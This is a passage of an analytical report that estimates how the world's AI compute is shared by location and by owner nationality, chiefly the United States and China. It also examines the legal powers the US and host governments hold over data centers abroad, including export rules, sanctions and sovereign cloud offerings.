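China's share in the database peaks in 2022 and then declines, but the researchers treat the peak with caution. The database covers so little of the world's computing power that a few large systems becoming public in the same year can raise a country's share sharply. If the country's later systems stay secret, its recorded share then falls. The decline since 2022 may be partly real, given American export controls and the enormous growth in American companies' spending, but the sizes of both the peak and the decline are uncertain.

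### The largest data centers

Lists of the largest AI data centers show an even greater American lead. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's list for July 2026 contained more than 60 sites worldwide that were running or under construction, and only three were in China. That is less than 5% of the sites, and about half of China's share in the customs data.

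Part of the difference arises because a list of very large sites leaves out the many smaller ones, where a country may keep most of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Huawei supplied with Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

Liang puts the combined capacity of the sites at about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. That would make the world total about 44 million, well above the estimate of roughly 31 million for mid-2026 based on sales figures. The discrepancy may arise because the 12 million includes unfinished sites and the 27% excludes them. In that case, about 8.5 million H100-equivalents were running and the rest were still under construction.

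Epoch AI's list has also grown, reaching 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. Construction alone could hardly have raised the share from 27% to 44% in two months, so sites newly added to the list probably account for much of the change. A country's number of sites can likewise rise from one edition to the next because Epoch AI has found more of them.

Other counts have AI in their headlines but measure something else. TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers*, from August 2026, gives the United States 15 of the world's 20 biggest "AI data centers". The article is about hyperscale data center markets, which are whole regions, such as Northern Virginia, with many buildings that run websites, email and business software. Its 15 out of 20, or 75%, matches the American share in the cluster database only by coincidence.

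### Electrical power

Power capacity gives the United States a smaller lead. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, describe a building-by-building model by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. It tracks more than 5,000 data centers outside China and over 1,000 inside it. For the end of 2026 the model gives these capacities, from which the shares follow:

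| Region | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 | 50% |
| China | 24 | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 15 | 14% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 14 | 13% |
| Latin America | 2 | 2% |

These figures seem to cover all kinds of data centers, since their total of about 111 gigawatts is far above Stanford HAI's estimate of 29.6 gigawatts for the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Even if AI capacity doubled during 2026, it would be only a little over half the total.

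A comparison with the customs estimate shows that data center power is a poor proxy for AI compute. The United States has 72% of the compute with 56 gigawatts of capacity, and China has 10% with 24, so the United States has about three times as much compute per gigawatt. Part of the gap arises because Chinese chips deliver less compute per megawatt, as the conversion rates for the Ascend models showed. The rest is probably because Chinese data centers devote a larger proportion of their capacity to ordinary computing or have halls still waiting for chips.

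China's capacity is also hard to measure, and Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with American regulators, several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China's capacity is larger than that of Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and larger than that of the rest of Asia.

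### Rankings that put the United Arab Emirates second

The world had roughly 7 million H100-equivalents of installed compute at the start of 2025 and about 20 million at the end. If the customs shares are roughly right, all countries other than the United States and China together had less than 4 million of the year-end total. Some popular rankings from 2025 put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, far ahead of China, with about 23 million H100-equivalents, but that figure can't be installed compute because it exceeds the world total.

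The electricity doesn't fit either. When Epoch AI's count of the world's chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, it estimated that they needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption, The Decoder reported. At the same rate, 23 million H100-equivalents would need more than 15 gigawatts.

The most likely explanation is that the rankings add planned capacity to running capacity. Lists of AI clusters often contain both, so readers have to separate them. The Federal Reserve shows existing clusters in one chart and planned expansion up to 2030 in another. But it put some planned clusters, including projects of up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, into the 2030 total because the data had no year for them.

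Planned capacity alone may not be enough to reach 23 million H100-equivalents. The campus that American and Emirati companies announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 has a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI's data centers had about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025, and at that rate the finished campus would hold about 4.5 million. A ranking's figure of 23 million must therefore include other projects, depend on future chips doing several times as much work per gigawatt, or include some capacity twice.

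Adding plans to the total also distorts the comparison with China. Gulf governments and their partners announce projects years ahead and at their full planned size, while Chinese companies reveal little about theirs. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information. Any ranking that mixes existing and planned clusters will therefore favor countries that publicize their plans. China would come second in a ranking of installed compute.

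### The estimates side by side

The customs estimate is the best single source for shares by location, since it has the widest coverage and measures compute directly instead of buildings or power. The other figures in the table are narrower in scope. The last row repeats the Oxford census of cloud regions from the previous section.

| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
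| Epoch AI, customs and production data | AI compute acquired since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| 何 | AI compute added in the first half of 2026 | 78% | – |
| 何 | Number of AI chips, whatever their speed | – | 18% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Liang | Number of the largest AI sites, running or under construction, July 2026 | – | 3 of more than 60 |
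| Everlyn and colleagues | Power capacity of data centers of all kinds, end of 2026 | 50% | 22% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Number of cloud regions with AI chips, whatever their size | 20% | 17% |

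## Shares by nationality of the owner

American companies and public bodies owned at least 79% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and probably no more than about 86%. Both figures are higher than the 72% located in the United States, because American companies also own many chips abroad. Companies based in mainland China owned just over 5%, or about 8% counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI publishes ownership estimates by company, not by country, so the American range comes from adding up the known American owners and working out how much of the rest could also be American.

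### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI takes the number of chips each designer has sold and divides it among the buyers. Chips that hyperscalers design for themselves are easy to assign. Google owned all of its TPUs through 2025, and Amazon owned all of its Trainium chips. Epoch counts Huawei's chips as Chinese-owned because the company has sold few abroad.

Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their owners, because the company has many customers and often sells through intermediaries. Around 20% of its revenue comes from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of them server manufacturers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia attributes 76% of its data center revenue from these customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. A count based on invoices would instead show Taiwan as one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

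Epoch AI therefore estimates each hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's data center revenue. Nvidia has said that large cloud companies provide about half of it, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much individual companies buy. For most of 2025, Epoch AI uses 21% for Microsoft, about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle. It then adjusts for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay:

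share of chips = share of revenue × (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Here *h* is the hyperscalers' combined share of the market and *d* is their discount. If *h* is 50% and *d* is 5–10%, each hyperscaler's share of the chips is about 3–6% larger than its share of revenue. Microsoft, with 21% of revenue, would have about 22% of the chips.

Some of these shares can be compared with other evidence. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised the figure to 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would mean that Meta spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia products during a year of rapid AI expansion. Oracle's share implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. About half of that amount was running at its Abilene site by September, which is a plausible proportion for its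 largest project.

Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the neocloud CoreWeave from its electrical power. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts running at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 781,000 H100-equivalents based on the likely mix of chips. Using the ratio of compute to power at Abilene instead gives 734,000. Including chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed brings the estimate to 852,000.

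Mistakes in dividing chips among the five hyperscalers don't affect national shares, because all five are American. A mistake in their combined share of Nvidia's chips would matter more. Epoch AI estimates that share at around 60% of all the Nvidia compute sold so far. Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60% of the world's stock, so if the hyperscalers' true share of Nvidia compute were 50%, their share of the world total would be about six percentage points lower. The American share would fall by less if other American companies owned some of the chips wrongly attributed to the hyperscalers.

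### The hyperscalers and China

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the computing power in Epoch AI's count of chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share amounts to about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Google had about 5 million of these, including almost 4 million in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The American share very probably rose too, though not necessarily by the same eight points as the five hyperscalers' share, since they could have gained at the expense of other American owners. One of those other owners, CoreWeave, seems to have grown faster than the world's stock. It had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023, mostly H100s, and 852,000 H100-equivalents two years later, which is at least 16 times as much compute. The world's stock grew about 11-fold over two years at the rate Emberson reports.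 China's share also fell during this period.

Chinese owners hold just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers. This includes about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, and most of the rest comes from Huawei. AMD contributes little. It sold $390 million of a China-market chip in 2025, or about 32,500 chips at the price Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese total doesn't imply that the Chinese government owns the chips.

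### The other 24%

Owners other than the hyperscalers and the recorded Chinese owners hold about 24% of the world's AI compute. The table divides this share as far as the evidence allows. Percentages are of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4.2% | American |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 | 2.7% | American |
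| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 | 0.6% | American |
| El Capitan supercomputer | 44,500 | 0.2% | American |
| Buyers of smuggled chips | 660,000 | 3% | Chinese |
| "Sovereign AI" projects | about 1.2 million | 6% | mostly neither American nor Chinese |
| Everyone else | about 1.4 million | 7% | unknown |

The figure for sovereign AI projects is a rough calculation. These government-backed projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia accounts for about 60% of the world's AI compute, and buyers acquired about two-thirds of the stock in that year:

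15% × 60% × ⅔ = 6%

Nvidia has said its sovereign AI sales come mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Many of the owners of these sovereign AI projects are non-American neoclouds. Hyperscalers may own a few of the projects, but Epoch AI thinks any overlap is small.

The last row probably includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, along with ordinary companies, universities and governments. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that also holds for chips, those 15 companies together own less than about 4% of the world's AI compute. Nobody has published a breakdown of the row's many small owners, so much of it could belong in the American total even if none of those 15 companies is American.

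### Bounds on the American share

The lower bound counts only owners known to be American:

71 + 4.2 + 2.7 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 78.7%, or about 79%

The loosest upper bound treats every chip without a recorded Chinese owner as American, which gives 100 − 5 = 95%. That is certainly too high, because it includes smuggled chips and the sovereign AI projects. Subtracting both gives a more realistic limit:

100 − 5 − 3 − 6 = 86%

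Owners of unknown nationality account for the seven points between the lower bound of 79% and the upper bound of 86% for the American share. Some of them must be American and others foreign, so a reasonable single estimate is in the low 80s. The lower bound is firmer than the upper, but it depends on the hyperscalers' share being 71%. Epoch AI put that share at "about two-thirds" in a newsletter, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. If it were 67%, the American lower bound would be about 75%.

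MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) also gives the older location figures of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, but describes the American share as what the country "controls". As ownership figures, these would understate the American share and put China's at almost three times its recorded ownership share.

### Changes since the end of 2025

The ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the world's stock has grown by at least half since then. Sales figures suggest about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. For the American owner share to have fallen from 79% to 72% by then, American companies would have had to buy only 59% of the new chips:

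(79% × 20.2 + 59% × 10.8) ÷ 31 = 72%

Liang's figures imply a larger world total of 44 million, which would make the threshold 66%. Either seems unlikely, since 何 reports that 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, where most buyers were presumably American.

The hyperscalers' share may have peaked. Nvidia said that other customers led the growth of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' combined share for that quarter to 53%. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs, which it will own. Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of these chips in 2026, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. When Anthropic buys TPUs instead of renting them from Google, the hyperscalers' share falls but the American share stays the same.

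### Owner share and site share compared

For the United States, the comparison rests on a simple identity:

owner share − site share = American-owned compute abroad − foreign-owned compute in the United States

All four terms are percentages of the world total. The owner share of 79–86% exceeds the site share of 72% by 7 to 14 percentage points, or about 1.4 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. American companies own more compute abroad than this difference if foreign companies own chips in the United States. For instance, if foreign companies owned 2% of the world's compute there, American companies would own 9–16% of the world's compute abroad.

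| | Site share | Owner share | Owner minus site |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 79–86% | +7 to +14 |
| China, with smuggled chips | about 10% | about 8% | about −2 |
| All other countries | about 18% | 6–13% | −5 to −12 |

The site estimates may run into 2026, while the owner estimates stop at the end of 2025. If the 72% American site share covers chips acquired through June 2026, the share at the end of 2025 was about 69%, as calculated earlier, and the difference between the owner and site shares grows to 10–17 points. On either date, the United States owns a larger share than it hosts. Even if the hyperscalers had only 67%, the known American owners would still exceed 72%.

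### Why subtraction doesn't work for China

China has about 10% of the world's AI compute by location and just over 5% by recorded owner. There is little sign that foreigners own the difference, which is almost half of the AI compute in China. Epoch AI knows of no American hyperscaler that uses Nvidia's China-market chips in data centers there, and Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese AI customers from other countries.

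Smuggled chips probably account for most of the gap, since only the site share is likely to include them. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips raises the Chinese owner share to about 8%, and its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents gives shares from about 6.5% to 13%. The true figure could be above the median. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the H100's ratio of compute to power, that is about 2.1 million H100-equivalents if the gigawatts refer to chips alone, or about 860,000 if they refer to whole data centers. Some of those chips may have arrived in 2026.

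The two estimates also cover different chips. The ownership data include Huawei's chips but not those of other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, while the site estimate includes China's domestic production. Any Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China after January 2026 would also be missing from the owner figures but might appear in the site figures. The American government had approved sales of the H200 to China, but none had shipped by the end of that month.

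The remaining difference of about two percentage points, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, is well within the uncertainty about smuggling alone, so it is unclear from the data whether China hosts more chips than it owns. The Oxford census of cloud regions showed that Chinese companies own some chips abroad, but Epoch AI considers it likely that most Chinese-owned chips are in China.

### Countries that host more than they own

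All other countries together host about 18% of the world's AI compute, but their companies and governments own only 6–13%. If few foreign companies own chips in the United States and few Chinese companies own them abroad, American companies own between 28% and 67% of the compute in these countries:

(18 − 13) ÷ 18 = 28%

(18 − 6) ÷ 18 = 67%

This range applies only to the group as a whole, because the ownership data don't divide the remaining owners by country. The EU very probably hosts more AI computing power than it owns, since European providers ran only a small share of the EU's cloud regions with AI chips in the Oxford census.

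Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom probably own more computing power than most of the group, since Nvidia's sovereign AI sales come mainly from these five. They may still host more than they own if American hyperscalers have large data centers there. The Netherlands is the most likely exception, because Nebius's chips count as Dutch wherever the company installs them.

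## US-owned data centers abroad and the legal control they give

American companies own a larger share of the world's AI compute than the United States hosts, so a good deal of their compute must be in other countries. International law allows a state to regulate activity on its territory and its own companies abroad. The American and Swedish governments therefore both have power over a Microsoft data center in Sweden, but they have different kinds of power.

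### How much American companies operate

The broadest evidence comes from Richardson and colleagues, who searched 193 countries and found 775 data center projects outside the United States, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then checked the underlying news reports and announcements by hand. Few projects have public chip counts, so investment serves as a rough proxy for compute.

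| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran less than a fifth of the projects but accounted for almost half of the investment, because their projects were larger. Their share of AI investment was between 56% and 81%, depending on how many of the unidentified operators were American. Among projects with a known operator, it was about 75%. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and miss most of the recent boom. The whole $360 billion equals a little over four months of worldwide AI capital spending at the 2026 rate.

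Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the American government could claim authority over, by location or through an operator. They start from an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of capacity is in the United States:

54% + (46% × 0.48) = 76%

Using the AI figure of 56% instead of 48% gives 80%. The 48% and 56% probably both overstate the share of capacity abroad that American operators run, because the sample contains few Chinese data centers. But the 54% isn't specific to AI, and it is well below the 72% of AI compute that is in the United States according to customs data. Starting from 72% and applying the 56% only to the 18% located outside both the United States and China gives about 82%, close to the American owner share calculated in the previous section.

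These percentages measure possible legal claims, which don't amount to control unless the government can enforce them.

### Orders for data held abroad

In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires cloud and communications companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Prosecutors need a judge's warrant for the content of a customer's files. On a rented AI cluster, that content could include training data, users' questions and a model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

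The CLOUD Act only lets US authorities obtain data. It doesn't let prosecutors switch off a customer's chips, and it doesn't require a company to decrypt files that only the customer can read. A company can ask the judge to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. EU data protection law generally doesn't recognise a foreign court's order without a supporting international agreement, so a company may risk penalties whether it complies or refuses.

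US intelligence agencies have separate powers under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. They can collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and compel communications companies to help. A court reviews the general procedures but doesn't approve each target. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help, and the new wording can cover some data center operators. The orders are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often they concern AI data centers abroad.

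Like the United States, China has laws that require its companies to give the government data they hold abroad, as Richardson and colleagues note.

### Export licenses

Export licenses apply to the chips themselves, so they also affect data centers that no American company owns or runs. In the 775-project sample, every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American-designed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, can refuse a license or attach conditions, such as security measures, regular reports or limits on who may use the chips. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, but the "foreign direct product rule" extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

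The United States has used these powers against countries that are not its rivals. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI policy brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), reports that the controls considerably delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of Nvidia chips for its first supercomputer.

The Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's stated purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers that accepted security conditions. Eighteen close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries had a basic limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027. American hyperscalers could apply to exceed these limits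 if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. The rule would thus have directly regulated how computing power was divided among countries by location.

The rule never took effect in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but that month, after protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not produce one for 18 months. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long period of doubt about which parts still applied. Meanwhile, the administration negotiated separately with some governments, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

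The episode still affected how other governments saw their dependence. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), by the think tank CNAS, argues that the caps showed the United States was able and willing to limit access to AI compute. It also reports calls for non-American compute, even among close allies.

### The rules of November 2026

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally withdraws the Diffusion Rule and adds two controls that affect third countries.

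Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Chips for companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American hyperscaler can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian company needs one. If the Bureau grants these licenses slowly, the rule will raise American companies' share of computing power in all five countries.

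The other control depends on the customer and applies to data centers anywhere. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

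Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. For an H100 this comes to:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

"Significant" means about 760 H100-equivalents, which use roughly half a megawatt. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle has about 900 times as many. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several small sites, because data centers that share work over a network count as one.

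This changes the law considerably. The Bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore buy chips legally and rent them to a customer who could not have imported them. Under the new rule, an owner or operator needs a license if it starts providing that much computing power to such a customer after the chips have arrived, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

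The government wrote the rule in an unusual way. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual comment period before the rule took effect. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may still change. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the Bureau's statements about whether earlier data center deals were legal could be challenged.

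The main practical limit is that the Bureau can't see who rents chips in Johor or Jakarta, so it relies on data centers to investigate their customers' ownership. It also puts pressure on host governments, since countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

### Sanctions and suspension of service

Sanctions can cut off an existing customer without any change to the chips. When the Treasury puts a person or organization on its sanctions list, American companies generally have to stop serving them, in any country. This applies to the companies' foreign branches, but to their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries only under some programs, such as the one for Iran. Treasury has to name its targets or have a program for a whole country, so it can't use the list to direct how a data center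 treats its other customers.

In February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions over the work of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole.

The order can also come from outside the United States. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Both cases involved email and office software. They are good evidence that an American company can quickly stop a service abroad, but weaker evidence about AI clusters, where a suspension would cost the company far more revenue.

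A host country's access also depends on commercial contracts, not just law, because a company can withdraw for its own reasons. OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK data center project in 2026 without an order from any government.

### Software, updates and spare parts

The people with administrator accounts on an AI cluster can usually stop it fastest. In a public cloud, they work for the cloud company, which can close a customer's account from another continent. Nvidia has much less immediate power over chips it has sold. It supplies the drivers and other software the chips need, but installed versions keep working without its help, and the company says its chips contain no "kill switch".

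The American government could act through either company. Its export rules cover AI chips and related software and technical help, so it could in principle stop updates and repairs for a given data center. The effects would be gradual. Security flaws would go unpatched, new AI models might not run on the old software, and broken chips would not be repaired.

During a 54-day stretch of a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions. If every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced about 0.9% of the cluster in that time, or about 6% a year. A country cut off from all supplies would lose far more from the lack of new chips than from the lack of spare parts, because its share of the growing world stock would shrink quickly even if nothing broke.

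### What the host government can do

A host government has power over a data center's land, building and workers. Its courts can order the local subsidiary to keep serving a customer, stop serving one or pay damages. Its regulators can inspect the subsidiary. In the EU, for instance, data protection authorities can enter a company's premises and examine its data processing equipment.

Host governments most often use their powers over permits and electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin in 2022. Richardson and colleagues found setbacks in 12% of the projects they recorded. Reports most often blamed political and regulatory problems in the host country or a shortage of money, power, staff or chips. In the Netherlands, the usual obstacle was environmental regulation. These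 powers work best before construction, because cutting electricity to a running data center also cuts off local hospitals, banks and ministries that use the center.

Seizure, the most extreme option, gives the host government the chips but not the former operator's accounts, encryption keys or software support. Local engineers could get the cluster working by erasing the servers and installing open-source software, but no one would supply it with new chips. The owner could also demand compensation under an investment treaty.

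The nearest recent precedent is the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with headquarters in Nijmegen. In September 2025 the government took powers over the company's major decisions. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left European carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands had legal authority over the headquarters, but its industry needed goods that China could block. A government that seized American AI chips would similarly depend on the United States for future chips.

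### An example of opposite orders

Governments have used data orders, export licenses, sanctions and permits, but there is no publicly known case of the American government ordering a company to shut down an AI data center abroad, or of a host government seizing one. The following conflict is therefore invented, though the American rule in it is real.

Suppose an American company runs a data center in Malaysia with 20,000 H100-equivalents and has rented 5,000 of them to a developer with a Chinese parent since early 2026. That is more than six times the threshold. The company applies for a license, but the Bureau refuses and tells it to end the service. The developer goes to a Malaysian court, which orders the company to honor the contract.

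The company can obey the American government by closing the developer's accounts, perhaps from an office in Seattle. Malaysia can then fine the company's subsidiary, cancel its permits or cut its power, but none of these would restore the developer's computing power. Seizing the servers might restore it after some weeks of work, but would also put at risk the other 15,000 H100-equivalents on the site and every later shipment of chips to Malaysia.

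If the company obeys the Malaysian court instead, it risks fines in the United States and the loss of access to new chips, and managers who willfully break export law can go to prison for up to 20 years. A hyperscaler earns most of its money at home, so it would very probably follow the American order and pay the Malaysian penalty.

The result could be different if a Malaysian company owned and ran the site. It would still need a license under the rule, but the American government would have no parent company to fine and no one with administrator accounts to instruct. It could put the Malaysian company on its Entity List, which would cut off further American technology, and threaten Malaysia with the other measures in the rule. An owner satisfied with its existing chips could still keep the customer, but one that planned to expand would probably have to drop the customer.

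Ownership thus lets the US government act most quickly on computing power already in use, while export licenses let it influence growth regardless of who owns the data centers. In a dispute, the US and host governments would probably bargain first. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries over claims made through operators, as it has done over data under the CLOUD Act.

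### "Sovereign" clouds

American cloud companies sell "sovereign clouds", which are supposed to protect customers from such conflicts. Meinhardt and colleagues sort these into three tiers by who runs them and how far they are cut off from the company's global network. The table shows how the powers described above apply to their examples and to Nvidia's "AI factories", complete AI data centers that local telecom companies often run.

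| Product | American order for data | American order to suspend service | American halt to chips and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: American company runs the cloud, with extra controls (Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud) | Works, except where only the customer has the encryption keys | Works | Works over time |
| Tier 2: European subsidiary of an American company (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | Uncertain, since the parent is American but the staff are in the EU | Uncertain for the same reason | Works over time |
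| Tier 2: local company runs American cloud technology (S3NS and Bleu in France) | Mostly blocked | Only indirect, through the supplier | Works over time |
| Tier 3: disconnected from the global network (Google Distributed Cloud) | Mostly blocked if local staff run it | No immediate effect | Works over time |
| Local company runs an Nvidia AI factory | Mostly blocked | No American cloud company to order | Works over time |

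The tiers differ most in protection against data orders. S3NS, owned mainly by the French defense company Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture of two French companies, uses Microsoft's. If Google and Microsoft can't reach the customers' data, they don't possess or control it. The protection is incomplete because a French operator with enough business in the United States may itself be under American jurisdiction.

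No tier offers protection in the last column. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign products often change the form of a country's dependence on American companies and sometimes increase it. For example, a customer that builds everything around Nvidia's software would have to rewrite much of its code to use another company's chips. The researchers also cite doubts that the disconnected systems are as isolated as their sellers claim. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the brief's four authors consults for Google, but these ties would more likely have made the brief's conclusions milder than harsher.

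The companies say the risk is small and that they would resist. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to compensate customers if they disclose data in violation of EU law. Microsoft has also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to withdraw. Amazon says it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020.

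Amazon's record suggests that such disclosures are rare for large organisations, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute between governments. A company that promises to go to court could still obey a ruling against it. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened so far. The code in Switzerland would be more useful against a suspension, because a European operator could keep running and maintaining the existing software, though it would still need chips.

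## Chinese use of chips inside and outside China

Chinese developers get AI compute from four sources: chips they buy legally, chips made in China, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in other countries. Only user share, which depends on whom the computing is done for, would include all four. The table shows how much each source provided by the end of 2025 and which of China's shares include it.

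| Source | H100-equivalents | Site share | Recorded owner share | User share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought legally | about 400,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Chips from Huawei and a few from AMD | about 650,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million | probably in part | no | yes |
| Chips rented abroad | no published total | no | no | yes |

The Huawei figure is China's recorded 5% of the world's stock minus Nvidia's chips. The compute inside China totals about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, including the median estimate of 660,000 for smuggling.

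### Chips bought legally

More than half of the Nvidia compute that China bought legally came from the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. China imported almost $18 billion of these chips between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the American government began to require a license for them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That was about 1.5 million chips, with the compute of only around 220,000 H100s. The same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s, so the controls reduced the compute Chinese buyers got for it by more than two-thirds. The loss was smaller for inference, because the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

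The American government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened American export controls further in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of exports of H200-class chips to China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so it provides as much compute as six or seven H20s.

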